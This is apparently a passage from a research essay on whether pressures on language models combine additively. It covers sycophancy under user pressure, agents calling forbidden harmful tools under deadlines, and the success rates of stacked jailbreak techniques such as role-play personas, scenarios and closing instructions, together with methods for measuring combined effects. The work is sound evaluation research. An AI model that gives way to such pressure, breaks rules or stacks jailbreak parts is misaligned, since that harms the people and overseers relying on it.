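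Even within one model, an opinion doesn't add the same amount to the log-odds on every question. The amount varied a lot between questions, and on the moral stories, the model's answers without pressure predicted about three quarters of that variation.

Huang and Cai also briefly tried steering the model towards another by adding a vector. This changed how much the model gave way, and stronger steering changed it more, but the questions on which it gave way did not come to resemble the target model's. Because they measure giving way relative to the neutral remark, the change in how much the model gives way is an interaction between steering and user pressure in percentage points, though the two could still add in log-odds.

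### System instructions and manipulative phrasing

An experiment with every combination of conditions can test additivity more directly. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) combined two system instructions, one that put accuracy first and one that put pleasing the user first, with four kinds of manipulative phrasing. These were demands for obedience, insults, conditional approval, and insistence that the model accept the user's version of reality. Each phrasing could be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 conditions. The researchers applied these to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. In the test of deference, the user also suggested a wrong answer, and another model judged whether the tested model accepted it.

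For each model they fitted

log-odds of giving in = β₀ + β_S·S + Σ β_k·D_k + Σ β_Sk·S·D_k.

S is −1 for the accuracy instruction and +1 for the pleasing one, and D_k is −1 when phrasing k is absent and +1 when it is present. So adding phrasing k changes the log-odds by 2(β_k − β_Sk) under the accuracy instruction and by 2(β_k + β_Sk) under the pleasing one. If β_Sk is zero, the two changes are equal and the effects of the phrasing and the instruction add. The table applies these formulas to the fourth phrasing, the insistence on the user's version of reality, which had the most consistent effect across models.

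| Model | Change in log-odds, accuracy instruction | Change in log-odds, pleasing instruction | Significant interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.2 | +4.2 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | +1.3 | No |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.9 | +1.5 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.2 | +1.3 | No |
| Qwen3-Max | +1.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.3 | −0.9 | Yes |

In the three open Qwen3 models, the effects of the instruction and the phrasing on giving in came close to adding in log-odds, since none of the twelve interaction terms was significant. In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the same phrasing made the model give in more under one instruction and less under the other. This reversal is likely but not certain, because the significance tests cover the difference between the two effects, not whether the second is below zero. An and colleagues suggest that such models have implicit moderation that dampens manipulation.

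Whether the effects add also depends on the outcome measured. The open Qwen3 models did show significant interactions when the outcome was whether the answer was correct. For Qwen3-32B, the same phrasing lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.6 under the accuracy instruction and by 1.5 under the instruction to please. Additive effects on sycophancy therefore don't imply additive effects on accuracy in the same model.

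The equation has no terms for pairs of phrasings, such as an insult combined with a demand for obedience. The 32 conditions provide enough data to estimate those terms, but An and colleagues fitted only the interactions with the system instruction. Their study therefore doesn't show whether two forms of user pressure add to each other.

### The wording of the pressure

Experimenters usually test a kind of pressure with one script and treat the script's effect as the effect of that pressure. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested how much the script matters. They chose factual questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings, then sent it a standard message in which a user asserted a particular false answer. Two of the researchers each wrote six new versions of that message before seeing any results. The table shows how much less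 often, on average, the models adopted the false answer with the twelve new versions than with the standard message.

| Model | Questions | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 |

Both writers' versions lowered the rate in every model, so one person's style can't explain the result. The versions also differed from one another. In Qwen, their effects ranged from a 22.2-point drop for the weakest to an 8.3-point rise for the strongest. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were so few questions, but they are at least as large as the 11-point median change that later training made to the effect of an opinion. This comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different questions and models, but it suggests that a difference between two training stages measured with one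 script could easily have come out differently with another.

A new wording can also change which questions a model gets wrong. After allowing for the model's answers without pressure, Huang and Cai used the effect of one line of user pressure on each question to predict the effect of another. For two wordings of the same opinion, this removed a median of 57% of the remaining prediction error. It removed 15% for two bare challenges and only 2% for an opinion paired with a challenge. "User pressure" thus covers several different pressures, so an elicitation distance counted in turns would need to specify what the user says in each one.

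### Deadlines, shortages and threatened failure

PropensityBench, the test in which the safe tool always fails and a harmful one works, applies pressure from the task. Sehwag and colleagues divide each type of pressure into five components and define 11 levels of intensity for each component. The components of time pressure, for instance, include how near the deadline is and how serious the consequences of a delay would be. They combine these levels into 12 increasingly forceful messages, sent by people of increasing rank. Each run begins with the task alone. The model has up to 12 turns before the next message arrives, and the run ends as soon as it calls the harmful tool.

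On average, the 12 models made a harmful choice in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the last message. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost reached its final rate by the fourth message, while GPT-4o's rate climbed steadily. A model's rate without pressure did not reliably predict its rate under pressure. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 started between 3% and 5% but finished at 46.1%, 77.8% and 12.2%, which are increases of 2.9, 4.5 and 1.3 in log-odds.

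These figures are cumulative, so they can only rise. They would rise even if a model had the same small chance p of making a harmful choice after the initial task and after every message, however strong the message was. The share after the initial task and 12 messages would then be 1 − (1 − p)¹³. The last column of the table uses each model's rate without pressure as p.

| Model | No pressure | By the last message | If the chance never changed |
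|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25.1% |

The messages clearly raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's chance of making a harmful choice. GPT-4o's total is almost exactly what repeated chances alone would produce, but pressure may still have affected it, because the formula assumes that a harmful choice is equally likely in every scenario. If a model never makes a harmful choice in some scenarios, repeated chances produce a lower total, which probably explains the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. With the same correction, repeated chances would explain only part of GPT-4o's rise, and pressure could explain the rest. Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message. Pressure could explain this, but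 the same pattern would appear if the model made a fresh decision whenever a message arrived.

Escalating pressure within one conversation doesn't separate the effect of the current level of pressure from that of the accumulated history. By the eighth message, the model's context contains seven weaker demands, a growing list of tool errors and the model's own earlier attempts. The later messages are also sent only in scenarios where the model has not yet failed, which are likely to be the least tempting. A developer could separate pressure from history by sending the eighth message in a new conversation, or by repeating the mildest message eight times.

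Dutta and colleagues made a related comparison for user pressure. They either spread the same cues over several turns or put them all in the last one, keeping the number of replies the same. Spreading them out raised the rate at which Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer by 27.3 points. The changes in Llama 3.2 3B (+9.5) and DeepSeek-R1 8B (−1.2) were not significant. So in at least one small model, spreading pressure over earlier turns matters even when its total content is fixed.

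When asked about the rules, models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so their answers would not have predicted these results. The average share of harmful choices by the last message was 64.2% when the tool had a harmless name, compared with 46.9% when it had a harmful one. The score without pressure comes only from runs with the harmful name, so these summary scores can't show whether the effects of the name and the pressure add up.

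### An incentive that lowers rule-breaking

A pressure can also move a model the other way. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave models business dilemmas in which following a company rule would hurt a company goal. The model could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. They presented each of 200 dilemmas once without added pressure and once with each of five pressures, including a personal incentive such as a bonus or promotion.

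Paid human participants broke the rule in 10.9% of cases without pressure and in 20.1% when they stood to gain. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke rules in most cases without pressure, but did so less often when offered a personal gain. Kawarada and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages self-serving behaviour. In one reply they quote, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the incentive but followed the rule because breaking it would put the whole organisation at risk. To a model, an incentive may partly be a sign that something improper is going on.

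GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases with a personal incentive. This is weaker evidence of a reduction, at least for GPT-5, because it rarely broke the rule even without pressure. It followed the rule in at least 65.0% of those cases and referred 31.3% to a superior, so it broke the rule in at most 3.7%. Its referrals changed more, rising to between 54.0% and 72.0% under the various pressures, so a test that counted only broken rules would have missed most of its response.

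In PropensityBench, by contrast, offers of influence and recognition made harmful choices more common. Differences between the tests could explain this. A model in GAIN can always pass the problem to someone else, whereas in PropensityBench only the harmful tool completes the task. Breaking a rule in GAIN is also sometimes the sensible choice, and the human participants agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Incentives therefore don't always push models in the same direction, and adding one to a deadline won't necessarily make their behavior worse.

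### Untested combinations

Kawarada and colleagues leave combinations of pressures to future work, and Sehwag and colleagues also applied one kind of task pressure at a time. Neither group fine-tuned the models, so their results don't show whether a deadline has more effect after a customer's training. Huang and Cai did vary training, but their contexts held at most one earlier answer and their tasks had no deadlines or failing tools. An and colleagues varied the system instruction but not the training, and added no long history. None of these studies tested whether an insistent user has more effect after hours of logs, or whether the effects of user pressure and task pressure add up. They also provide no direct measurement, on any scale, of a fine-tuned agent with a long history, a deadline and an employee making a fifth demand.

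## What do experiments with combined jailbreaks show?

Jailbreak research provides limited evidence on combined user pressure. Attackers often use several techniques in one prompt, but few studies test the techniques both separately and together, and the broadest of these used models that are now old.

### 132 ordered pairs of techniques

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of 12 simple techniques for rewording a harmful request, including paraphrase, translation and fictional framing. A language model applied one technique to the request and then a second to the result. The researchers tried all 132 ordered pairs on 520 requests, against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek chat model. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was unsafe and served the purpose of the original request.

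Most techniques were weak alone. They succeeded on average 14.8% of the time against GPT-3.5, 11.9% against DeepSeek and 7.0% against GPT-4, although one succeeded between 46.6% and 69.9% of the time. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) succeeded more often than either of their techniques alone, and no pair did so on all three models.

Bugnot and colleagues checked whether traces of both techniques in each pair survived in the final prompt, and dropped the half of the pairs in which this happened least often. Of the roughly 66 pairs left, between a tenth and just over a quarter worked better than either technique alone. The others did not necessarily do worse than their stronger technique, because the charts group pairs that only matched one of their techniques with pairs that fell below it. The researchers describe interference as common but don't report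 how many pairs did worse.

The order of the techniques mattered a good deal. Pairs tended to fail when a technique that alters the form of the text came first, because the second rewrite then erased those changes or had little to work with. The strongest technique was more effective when applied second than first, but in either position it was generally less effective than it was alone.

A pair of techniques can also succeed more often than either one alone and still fall short of additivity. Suppose that a plain request succeeds 0.1% of the time, each of two techniques succeeds 10% of the time, and the pair succeeds 15% of the time. Bugnot and colleagues would count this as synergy, but the pair does worse than additivity predicts, which is 19.9% if the effects are added in percentage points and about 92% if they are added in log-odds. Readers can't tell which of the study's pairs are like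 this, because it lists no success rates for the plain requests.

Even the 5% to 14% may be too high. The researchers counted any positive difference, so a pair exactly as strong as its better member would have appeared stronger about half the time by chance. They also measured each pair only on the requests where both techniques left a trace, but measured single techniques on all 520. If those requests were easier, the pairs had an advantage.

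### Many-shot prompts and fine-tuning

Anil and colleagues (2024) added two other techniques to the examples in many-shot prompts. An instruction that conflicted with the model's safety training made harmful replies more likely at every context length. A string of characters optimised against the model had a large effect with no examples and a much smaller one in long contexts.

A ceiling probably doesn't explain the second result, because the log-probability of the harmful replies the researchers measured was still very low in the long contexts. They suspect that the string worked only at a certain position in the prompt, and each added example moved it. If so, the interaction is weak evidence about how a long context changes the model's disposition. A string optimised for the longer prompt might have kept its effect, but they did not test this.

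In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) combined jailbreaks with harmful fine-tuning. They found that a jailbreak had a larger effect when the training included it than when it was only applied afterwards.

### Role play taken apart

The best evidence on additivity comes from a full factorial experiment by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), reported in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests. The table gives the average share of harmful replies from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, across four versions of the role play. The predictions come from adding the separate effects of the parts.

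| Parts present | Harmful replies | Predicted by adding points | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | | |
| Persona | 17.7% | | |
| Scenario | 19.3% | | |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | | |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.1% | 24.2% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 30.2% | 32.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 35.6% | 41.4% |

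Every combination had a success rate far above both predictions. None of the rates is close to 0% or 100%, so this looks like strong evidence of synergy even when effects are measured in log-odds.

Averaging over easy and hard requests could also produce this pattern. Without role play, the three models gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the requests from one benchmark and between 14.5% and 35.4% of those from the other. Suppose a model always answers 13% of requests and answers the others 0.1% of the time, and that each of two parts multiplies the odds on those others by 30. The overall rate is then 13.1% with neither part, 15.5% with either one and 54.2% with both, much like the persona and the scenario in the table. Adding the two changes in the log-odds of the overall rate would predict only 18.3% with both parts, even though the effects add exactly on every request they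 affect. The prediction is too low because the requests the model always answers keep the overall rate at 13% or more, so a large change in log-odds on the hard requests can barely change the log-odds of the overall rate.

The eight averages are compatible with additivity on some scale. If the persona adds 3 units, the scenario 4 and the closing instructions 5, the totals for the eight rows are 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12, and the rates rise in exactly that order. A curve from totals to rates would be nearly flat at first, then steep, then less steep. The averages therefore can't establish that the parts interact on every scale. Analyzing each request separately could reveal more.

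Such a curve would also explain why the interaction between scenario and closing instructions changed sign with a persona. After adding a fourth model, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated an interaction contrast of +35.0 percentage points without a persona and −9.2 with one. Without a persona, the scenario and closing instructions would start on the flat portion of the curve, whereas with one they would start closer to the steep portion and have less room above them. The graders marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. If all those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either contrast could change sign, though that is unlikely.

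A factorial experiment with newer models found little interaction. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 190 harmful requests and separately changed the language of two parts of each. Of eight interactions tested in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was in DeepSeek, where translating both parts into Spanish lowered the refusal rate by 4.7 points less than the sum of the separate effects. The other seven results support additivity only weakly, because changing either part had an average effect of at most about 8 points. That is probably too small for 190 requests to show whether the effects add on one scale rather than another. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every condition, so an interaction would have been almost impossible to detect.

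### Selected combinations and extreme rates

Most reports of combined jailbreaks come from people looking for attacks that work, who have little reason to publish the ones that don't. If Bugnot and colleagues had reported only their successes, readers would have seen at most 18 synergistic pairs and none of the other 114.

Testing many combinations and reporting only the best one exaggerates its strength, even if the report is otherwise complete. Suppose that 132 combinations each have a true success rate of 10%, the same as the individual jailbreaks in them, and a team tries each combination on 50 requests. There is about a 70% chance that at least one combination will score 22% or more. A reader who sees only that result will think that combining the jailbreaks roughly doubled their success rate, when the difference is due to chance.

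Records of real attacks have a similar problem. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the jailbreak conversations that annotators labelled used several techniques. One well-known combination succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%), while the two families of technique it draws on succeeded in 15.1% and 11.9% of the conversations that used them. The higher rate is only weak evidence of synergy, because attackers chose that combination when it already had a reputation for working. With only 22 conversations, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

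Unlike jailbreak combinations, which are selected for their effect, the bank's combination of support data, long logs and an insistent employee came together by accident. The bank could learn little about how often accidental combinations are dangerous, even from an unbiased list of the strongest jailbreak combinations.

Single techniques also tend to have success rates near 0% or 100%, where floor and ceiling effects make interactions hard to interpret. Against GPT-4, nine of the 12 techniques that Bugnot and colleagues tested succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two never succeeded in 520 attempts. Success rates against current models are often near zero as well. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), no family of attacks succeeded in more than 8.75% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. When single techniques succeed this rarely, a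 combination may succeed much more often even if their effects are no more than additive in log-odds.

Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. The first condition is not met when a combined attack gets 25 attempts per request and a single attack gets one. The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changed how many attempts two techniques were allowed and how one of them searched for prompts, one technique's lead of 32 percentage points over the other became a deficit of 50.

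### Willingness and the quality of the answer

A success score can mix two effects that change in opposite directions. One scoring method that Nguyen and colleagues used has the published form

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The first factor measures willingness and the second measures quality. A second technique can therefore lower the score while making the model more willing to comply, just as strong steering can lower the count of bad answers while strengthening the preference for them.

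A jailbreak's measured success can depend heavily on how replies are scored. Nguyen and colleagues tested one translation-based attack on 150 combinations of request and model. It succeeded in 96.0% of them when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when another model graded the replies for refusal and quality. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they inspected were just translations of the request back into English.

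The role-play experiment shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Combining a persona with a scenario produced refusals 23.6% of the time and harmful replies 50.5% of the time. Combining the scenario with closing instructions produced almost the same refusal rate, 23.7%, but harmful replies 65.8% of the time. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful help. Counting only refusals would have made the two pairs look equally strong.

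Combining jailbreak techniques may reduce the quality of a model's answers more than using one alone, because it makes prompts longer and more complicated. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, some of which combined several techniques, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Accuracy generally fell further with jailbreaks that added more text (rank correlation 0.69).

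A combination that fails in an older model because the model loses track of the task may therefore succeed in a stronger one, even if both are equally willing to comply. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may thus not apply to current models. Jailbreaks may still reduce quality more for agents than for models answering single questions. In a preliminary agentic test by Zhu and colleagues, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful fell by an average of 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks.

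### What a failed combination reveals

A combination of two jailbreak techniques sometimes fails only because of how they change the prompt, so a failure doesn't show that both act on the same weakness in the model. If the second rewriting erases the first, the model receives only one technique. Two rewritings can also change the request so much that a full answer no longer serves its original purpose, which Bugnot and colleagues would score as a failure. Their results are therefore better evidence about which rewritings are compatible than about the model's dispositions.

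When both techniques reach the model intact, an increase in useless answers suggests lost capability, while an increase in refusals suggests that the second technique made the request easier to recognise as an attack. If the pair succeeds on exactly the same requests as the stronger technique alone, the two may share a target, or the second may be too weak to affect the remaining requests.

The effects of two parts of a model can overlap without one part working through the other. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of two parts of Llama-3.1-8B with those from a prompt without the closing instructions. On 32 requests, replacing the first part's output reduced the rate of harmful replies by 40.6 percentage points, replacing the second's reduced it by 34.4, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1, less than the sum of 75.0. If the first part had worked through the second, holding the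 second at its original output should have weakened the first part's effect, but that effect was unchanged.

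## How can a combined effect be measured?

None of the experiments so far varied all four pressures at once. A developer with access to a model's weights and activations could vary all four in that model for one behaviour, such as the bank's agent skipping an approval.

### Doses and combinations

The developer would first measure each pressure alone to find its elicitation distance, say the dose at which the model skips 5% of approvals. The experiment would then combine the pressures, using three levels of each: none, one third of that distance and two thirds of it. The model would pass a test of any of these doses alone. Under Loewe additivity, one third of one pressure's distance plus two thirds of another's would bring the rate to 5%, so combining two pressures at a time would be enough to test for Loewe additivity.

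Four pressures, each at three levels including zero, make 3⁴ = 81 cells. One cell has no pressure, 8 have one, 24 have two, 32 have three and 16 have all four.

The agent would attempt the same tasks in every cell, and the researchers would measure its behaviour in two ways. First, they would record what it did over a whole run, including whether it finished the job, because garbled output can pass for good behaviour. Second, they would stop at a fixed decision point and record the log-probabilities of the command that skips the approval and the command that requests it. As in the persona experiments, the second method detects very low rates of a behaviour without thousands of runs, but it covers only the commands the researchers thought of.

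They would then fit two equations for the log-odds. The additive equation has 9 parameters: a baseline and a separate effect for each dose of each pressure. The second equation adds a term for every pair of doses from different pressures, for a total of 33. The additive equation can be fitted to the 9 cells with at most one pressure, which are the tests developers already run, and used to predict the other 72. The second can be fitted to the 33 cells with at most two pressures and used to predict the 48 with three or four. These tests are harder than predicting cells left out at random, because most of those cells would have measured neighbours.

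The direction of an error matters because an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate raises a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that the usual error scores for rare events fail when an estimate is zero, and proposes a family of scores that avoids this problem.

### How many runs it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

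n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. For 1% against 2%, that is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation, with simulation for cases where both conditions share their test items. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many runs.

With 2,300 runs in each of 81 cells, the experiment needs about 186,000 runs. If each run reads 100,000 tokens once, the experiment uses nearly 19 billion tokens, which would cost about $19,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. An agent that rereads its context at every step would cost more. Estimating only the average effect of each pressure takes far fewer runs. Each level of a pressure occurs in 27 cells, so 86 runs per cell give about 2,300 runs at each level and 7,000 in total.

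Interactions are what make the experiment expensive. Take N runs split evenly among the four cells of two on-off pressures, with the same variance σ² in every cell. The main effect of one pressure is the mean of the N/2 runs with it minus the mean of the N/2 runs without it, and its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The interaction contrast combines four means of N/4 runs each, so its variance is

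4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so an interaction as big as the main effect needs four times the sample. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that an interaction is typically half as big as the main effect, which raises the factor to 16. Under that assumption, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

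The factor depends on these assumptions. If a pressure adds 40 points when another is present and nothing otherwise, its main effect (the average over runs with and without the other pressure) is 20 points and the interaction is 40, so the same sample is enough for both. A developer who tests a pressure alone measures its effect with the other absent. That estimate has a variance of 8σ²/N, and measuring an interaction of the same size takes only twice the sample.

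Equal variance is a poor assumption when failures are rare. On the log-odds scale, the variance of a cell's estimate is about 1/[np(1 − p)], or roughly one divided by the number of failures. In the bank's example, the failure rate is 1% with neither pressure, 3% with one and 4% with the other. The joint rate would be 6% if the effects add in percentage points, or about 11% if they add in log-odds. If the true joint rate is 6%, ruling out additivity in log-odds takes about 2,900 runs in each of the four cells, nearly 12,000 in all. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the cell with no pressure, where only about 29 runs fail. Detecting the rise from 1% to 3% takes about 760 runs in each of two cells, so testing the interaction takes nearly eight times as many runs in total.

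### Tasks, wordings and training runs as clusters

These figures assume that every run is independent, but a task that tempts the agent once will probably tempt it again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters of related results. If all the answers in a cluster agree, the cluster counts as one observation. A common approximation for the effective number of independent runs divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. With 23 runs on each of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 5.4, so the 2,300 runs are equivalent to about 430 independent ones.

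Using the same tasks in every cell recovers some of this loss, because a task's general difficulty cancels when the task is compared with itself, though differences in how tasks respond to pressure remain. Having few clusters can also make intervals unreliable. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The wordings of the user's demands are clusters too, so a study with one script per kind of pressure has only one cluster for each kind.

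Training runs are the most expensive clusters. Two runs on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which sets, for example, the order of the examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, two of 12 open models became significantly misaligned with both seeds tested, and three more did with only one.

*CircuitLens* (2026), a study of how to select training data for mathematical reasoning, shows how to include seeds in the analysis. It modeled the log-odds of a correct answer with a separate baseline for each problem and a separate baseline and treatment effect for each of five seeds. The average effect was 0.256, but its standard deviation between seeds was 0.372. With that much variation, about 17 seeds would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, no matter how many answers each model gave. With five seeds, a test based only on the seeds can't reach the 5% level even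 if all five effects have the same sign, because its smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different tasks or models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions. The log-odds of the intended answers rose on average but fell on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), some models judged moral stories more leniently when the stories were in Chinese and others judged them more harshly, so the average effect was close to zero.

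For the bank, suppose a combination of pressures adds 2 to the log-odds of skipping an approval on half the tasks and subtracts 2 on the other half. The average change in log-odds is zero, but if every task started with a 1% skip rate, the overall rate would rise to 3.5%, because the model would now skip the approval 6.9% of the time on half the tasks. The analysis should therefore estimate how much the interaction varies between tasks as well as its average. An and colleagues allowed for repeated use of the same questions in their standard errors, but that corrects only the uncertainty of the average.

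### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

A developer may care about failures that occur once in a million runs, which are too rare to show up in a grid of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the inputs most likely to cause a failure. For each test input, the method estimates the probability p that the model produces the bad output, either from log-probabilities or by repeated sampling. It scores each input as −log(−log p) and, for the highest scores, fits a line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed it. If the relationship is linear, −log p for the worst of n inputs falls as a power of n.

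For example, suppose −log p is 16 for the worst of 100 inputs, a probability of about one in nine million, and halves whenever the number of inputs, n, grows a hundredfold. It would then be 8 for the worst of 10,000 inputs (a probability of 0.03%) and 4 for the worst of a million (1.8%).

In tests with up to 90,000 inputs, the forecasts for specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about power seeking and self-preservation, using 100,000 different system prompts as inputs. These are good results for a hard problem, but the study changed only the number of inputs between test and deployment, not the kind of input.

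Even if the effects of two pressures add perfectly, combining them would bend the line used to forecast the worst case. If a second pressure adds 3 to the log-odds of every input in the example, a line fitted to the top tenth of 100 inputs gives a forecast of about 8% for the worst of a million, but the true figure is 27%. An interaction between the pressures could also change which inputs are worst. If one input in 10,000 contains a cue that matters only after fine-tuning, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the other inputs would not reveal the effect. Log-probabilities can also mislead, because training or a long context may change how the model words a harmful answer. The probability of the chosen wording could then fall while harmful answers become more common.

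Importance sampling doesn't require choosing a wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered a model to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the unsteered model was to give it. With 500 samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000. In a grid of conditions, answers from the steered cells could be weighted in the same way to estimate probabilities in the unsteered cells. But the method has so far worked on single replies, and the weights would vary far more over a six-hour run. It would also miss any kind of failure that steering doesn't bring out.

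Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one harmful request, but a 0.15% chance for one of the request's 25 rewordings. A forecast therefore needs many wordings for each combination of conditions.

### Behaviour after the pressure ends

If the employee gives up after the fifth demand, the bank would want to know whether the agent goes back to requesting approvals. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) distinguishes a switch in behaviour from a lasting switch. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted a piece of text partway through, and grouped the resulting text by similarity.

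Two runs without any insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting about 40 tokens into one of the two runs was enough to raise this to 50%. The largest increase over the 35% baseline was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

Lasting change depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept everything, the share reached about 50% at 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500. Fewer runs stayed in the particular cluster that the insertion had led to. About 16% did so with the 12,000-character limit, and with the full history the share first reached half at around 1,500 tokens. The clusters reflect what the text was like, not necessarily whether it was harmful, and both models tested came from OpenAI. Still, the half-effect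 dose was about 40 tokens on one measure and 1,500 on another, so researchers who report an elicitation distance need to specify when they measured the behaviour.

User pressure can last in the same way. For five cases where the effect was large, *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured how far models' answers remained from their original ones after an instruction to start afresh. The gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message and 0.278 without the two strongest. It fell close to zero only when every pressure message was removed. Dutta and colleagues found that deleting all the pressure restored the right answer in 95 of 126 cases, while starting a new conversation restored it in 114. Something else in the history, perhaps the model's own earlier replies, must have sustained some of the wrong answers.

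The grid could include a test of whether the behaviour persists after the pressure ends. At a set step, the researchers can stop the demands, delete the bad examples or switch off the steering, then let the agent work for another twenty steps. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the history it produced, they can give the fine-tuned agent's history to the original model. If the original model keeps skipping approvals, the history alone is enough to sustain the behaviour.

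### A full grid or a search for the worst case

A grid spends most of its runs on harmless combinations. A search instead tries a few combinations, keeps the worst and varies the doses around them. It needs fewer runs and can find a dangerous dose between the grid's levels. But its results can't show how quickly the risk rises elsewhere or whether the effects add, because it avoids the harmless combinations needed for that comparison. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a search also doesn't measure how probable the failures are.

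Eshra and colleagues' own method estimates the probability of a failure while searching for prompts that cause it. It draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the worst fraction, generates more prompts at least as bad, and repeats. If two rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 30% of the final prompts cause the failure, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough in their tests, which covered overlong and repetitive answers. The estimated probability applies only to the chosen distribution. They built theirs from strings of tokens, so they don't claim to estimate how often failures occur in use. The bank would need a distribution over realistic combinations of training data, logs and demands.

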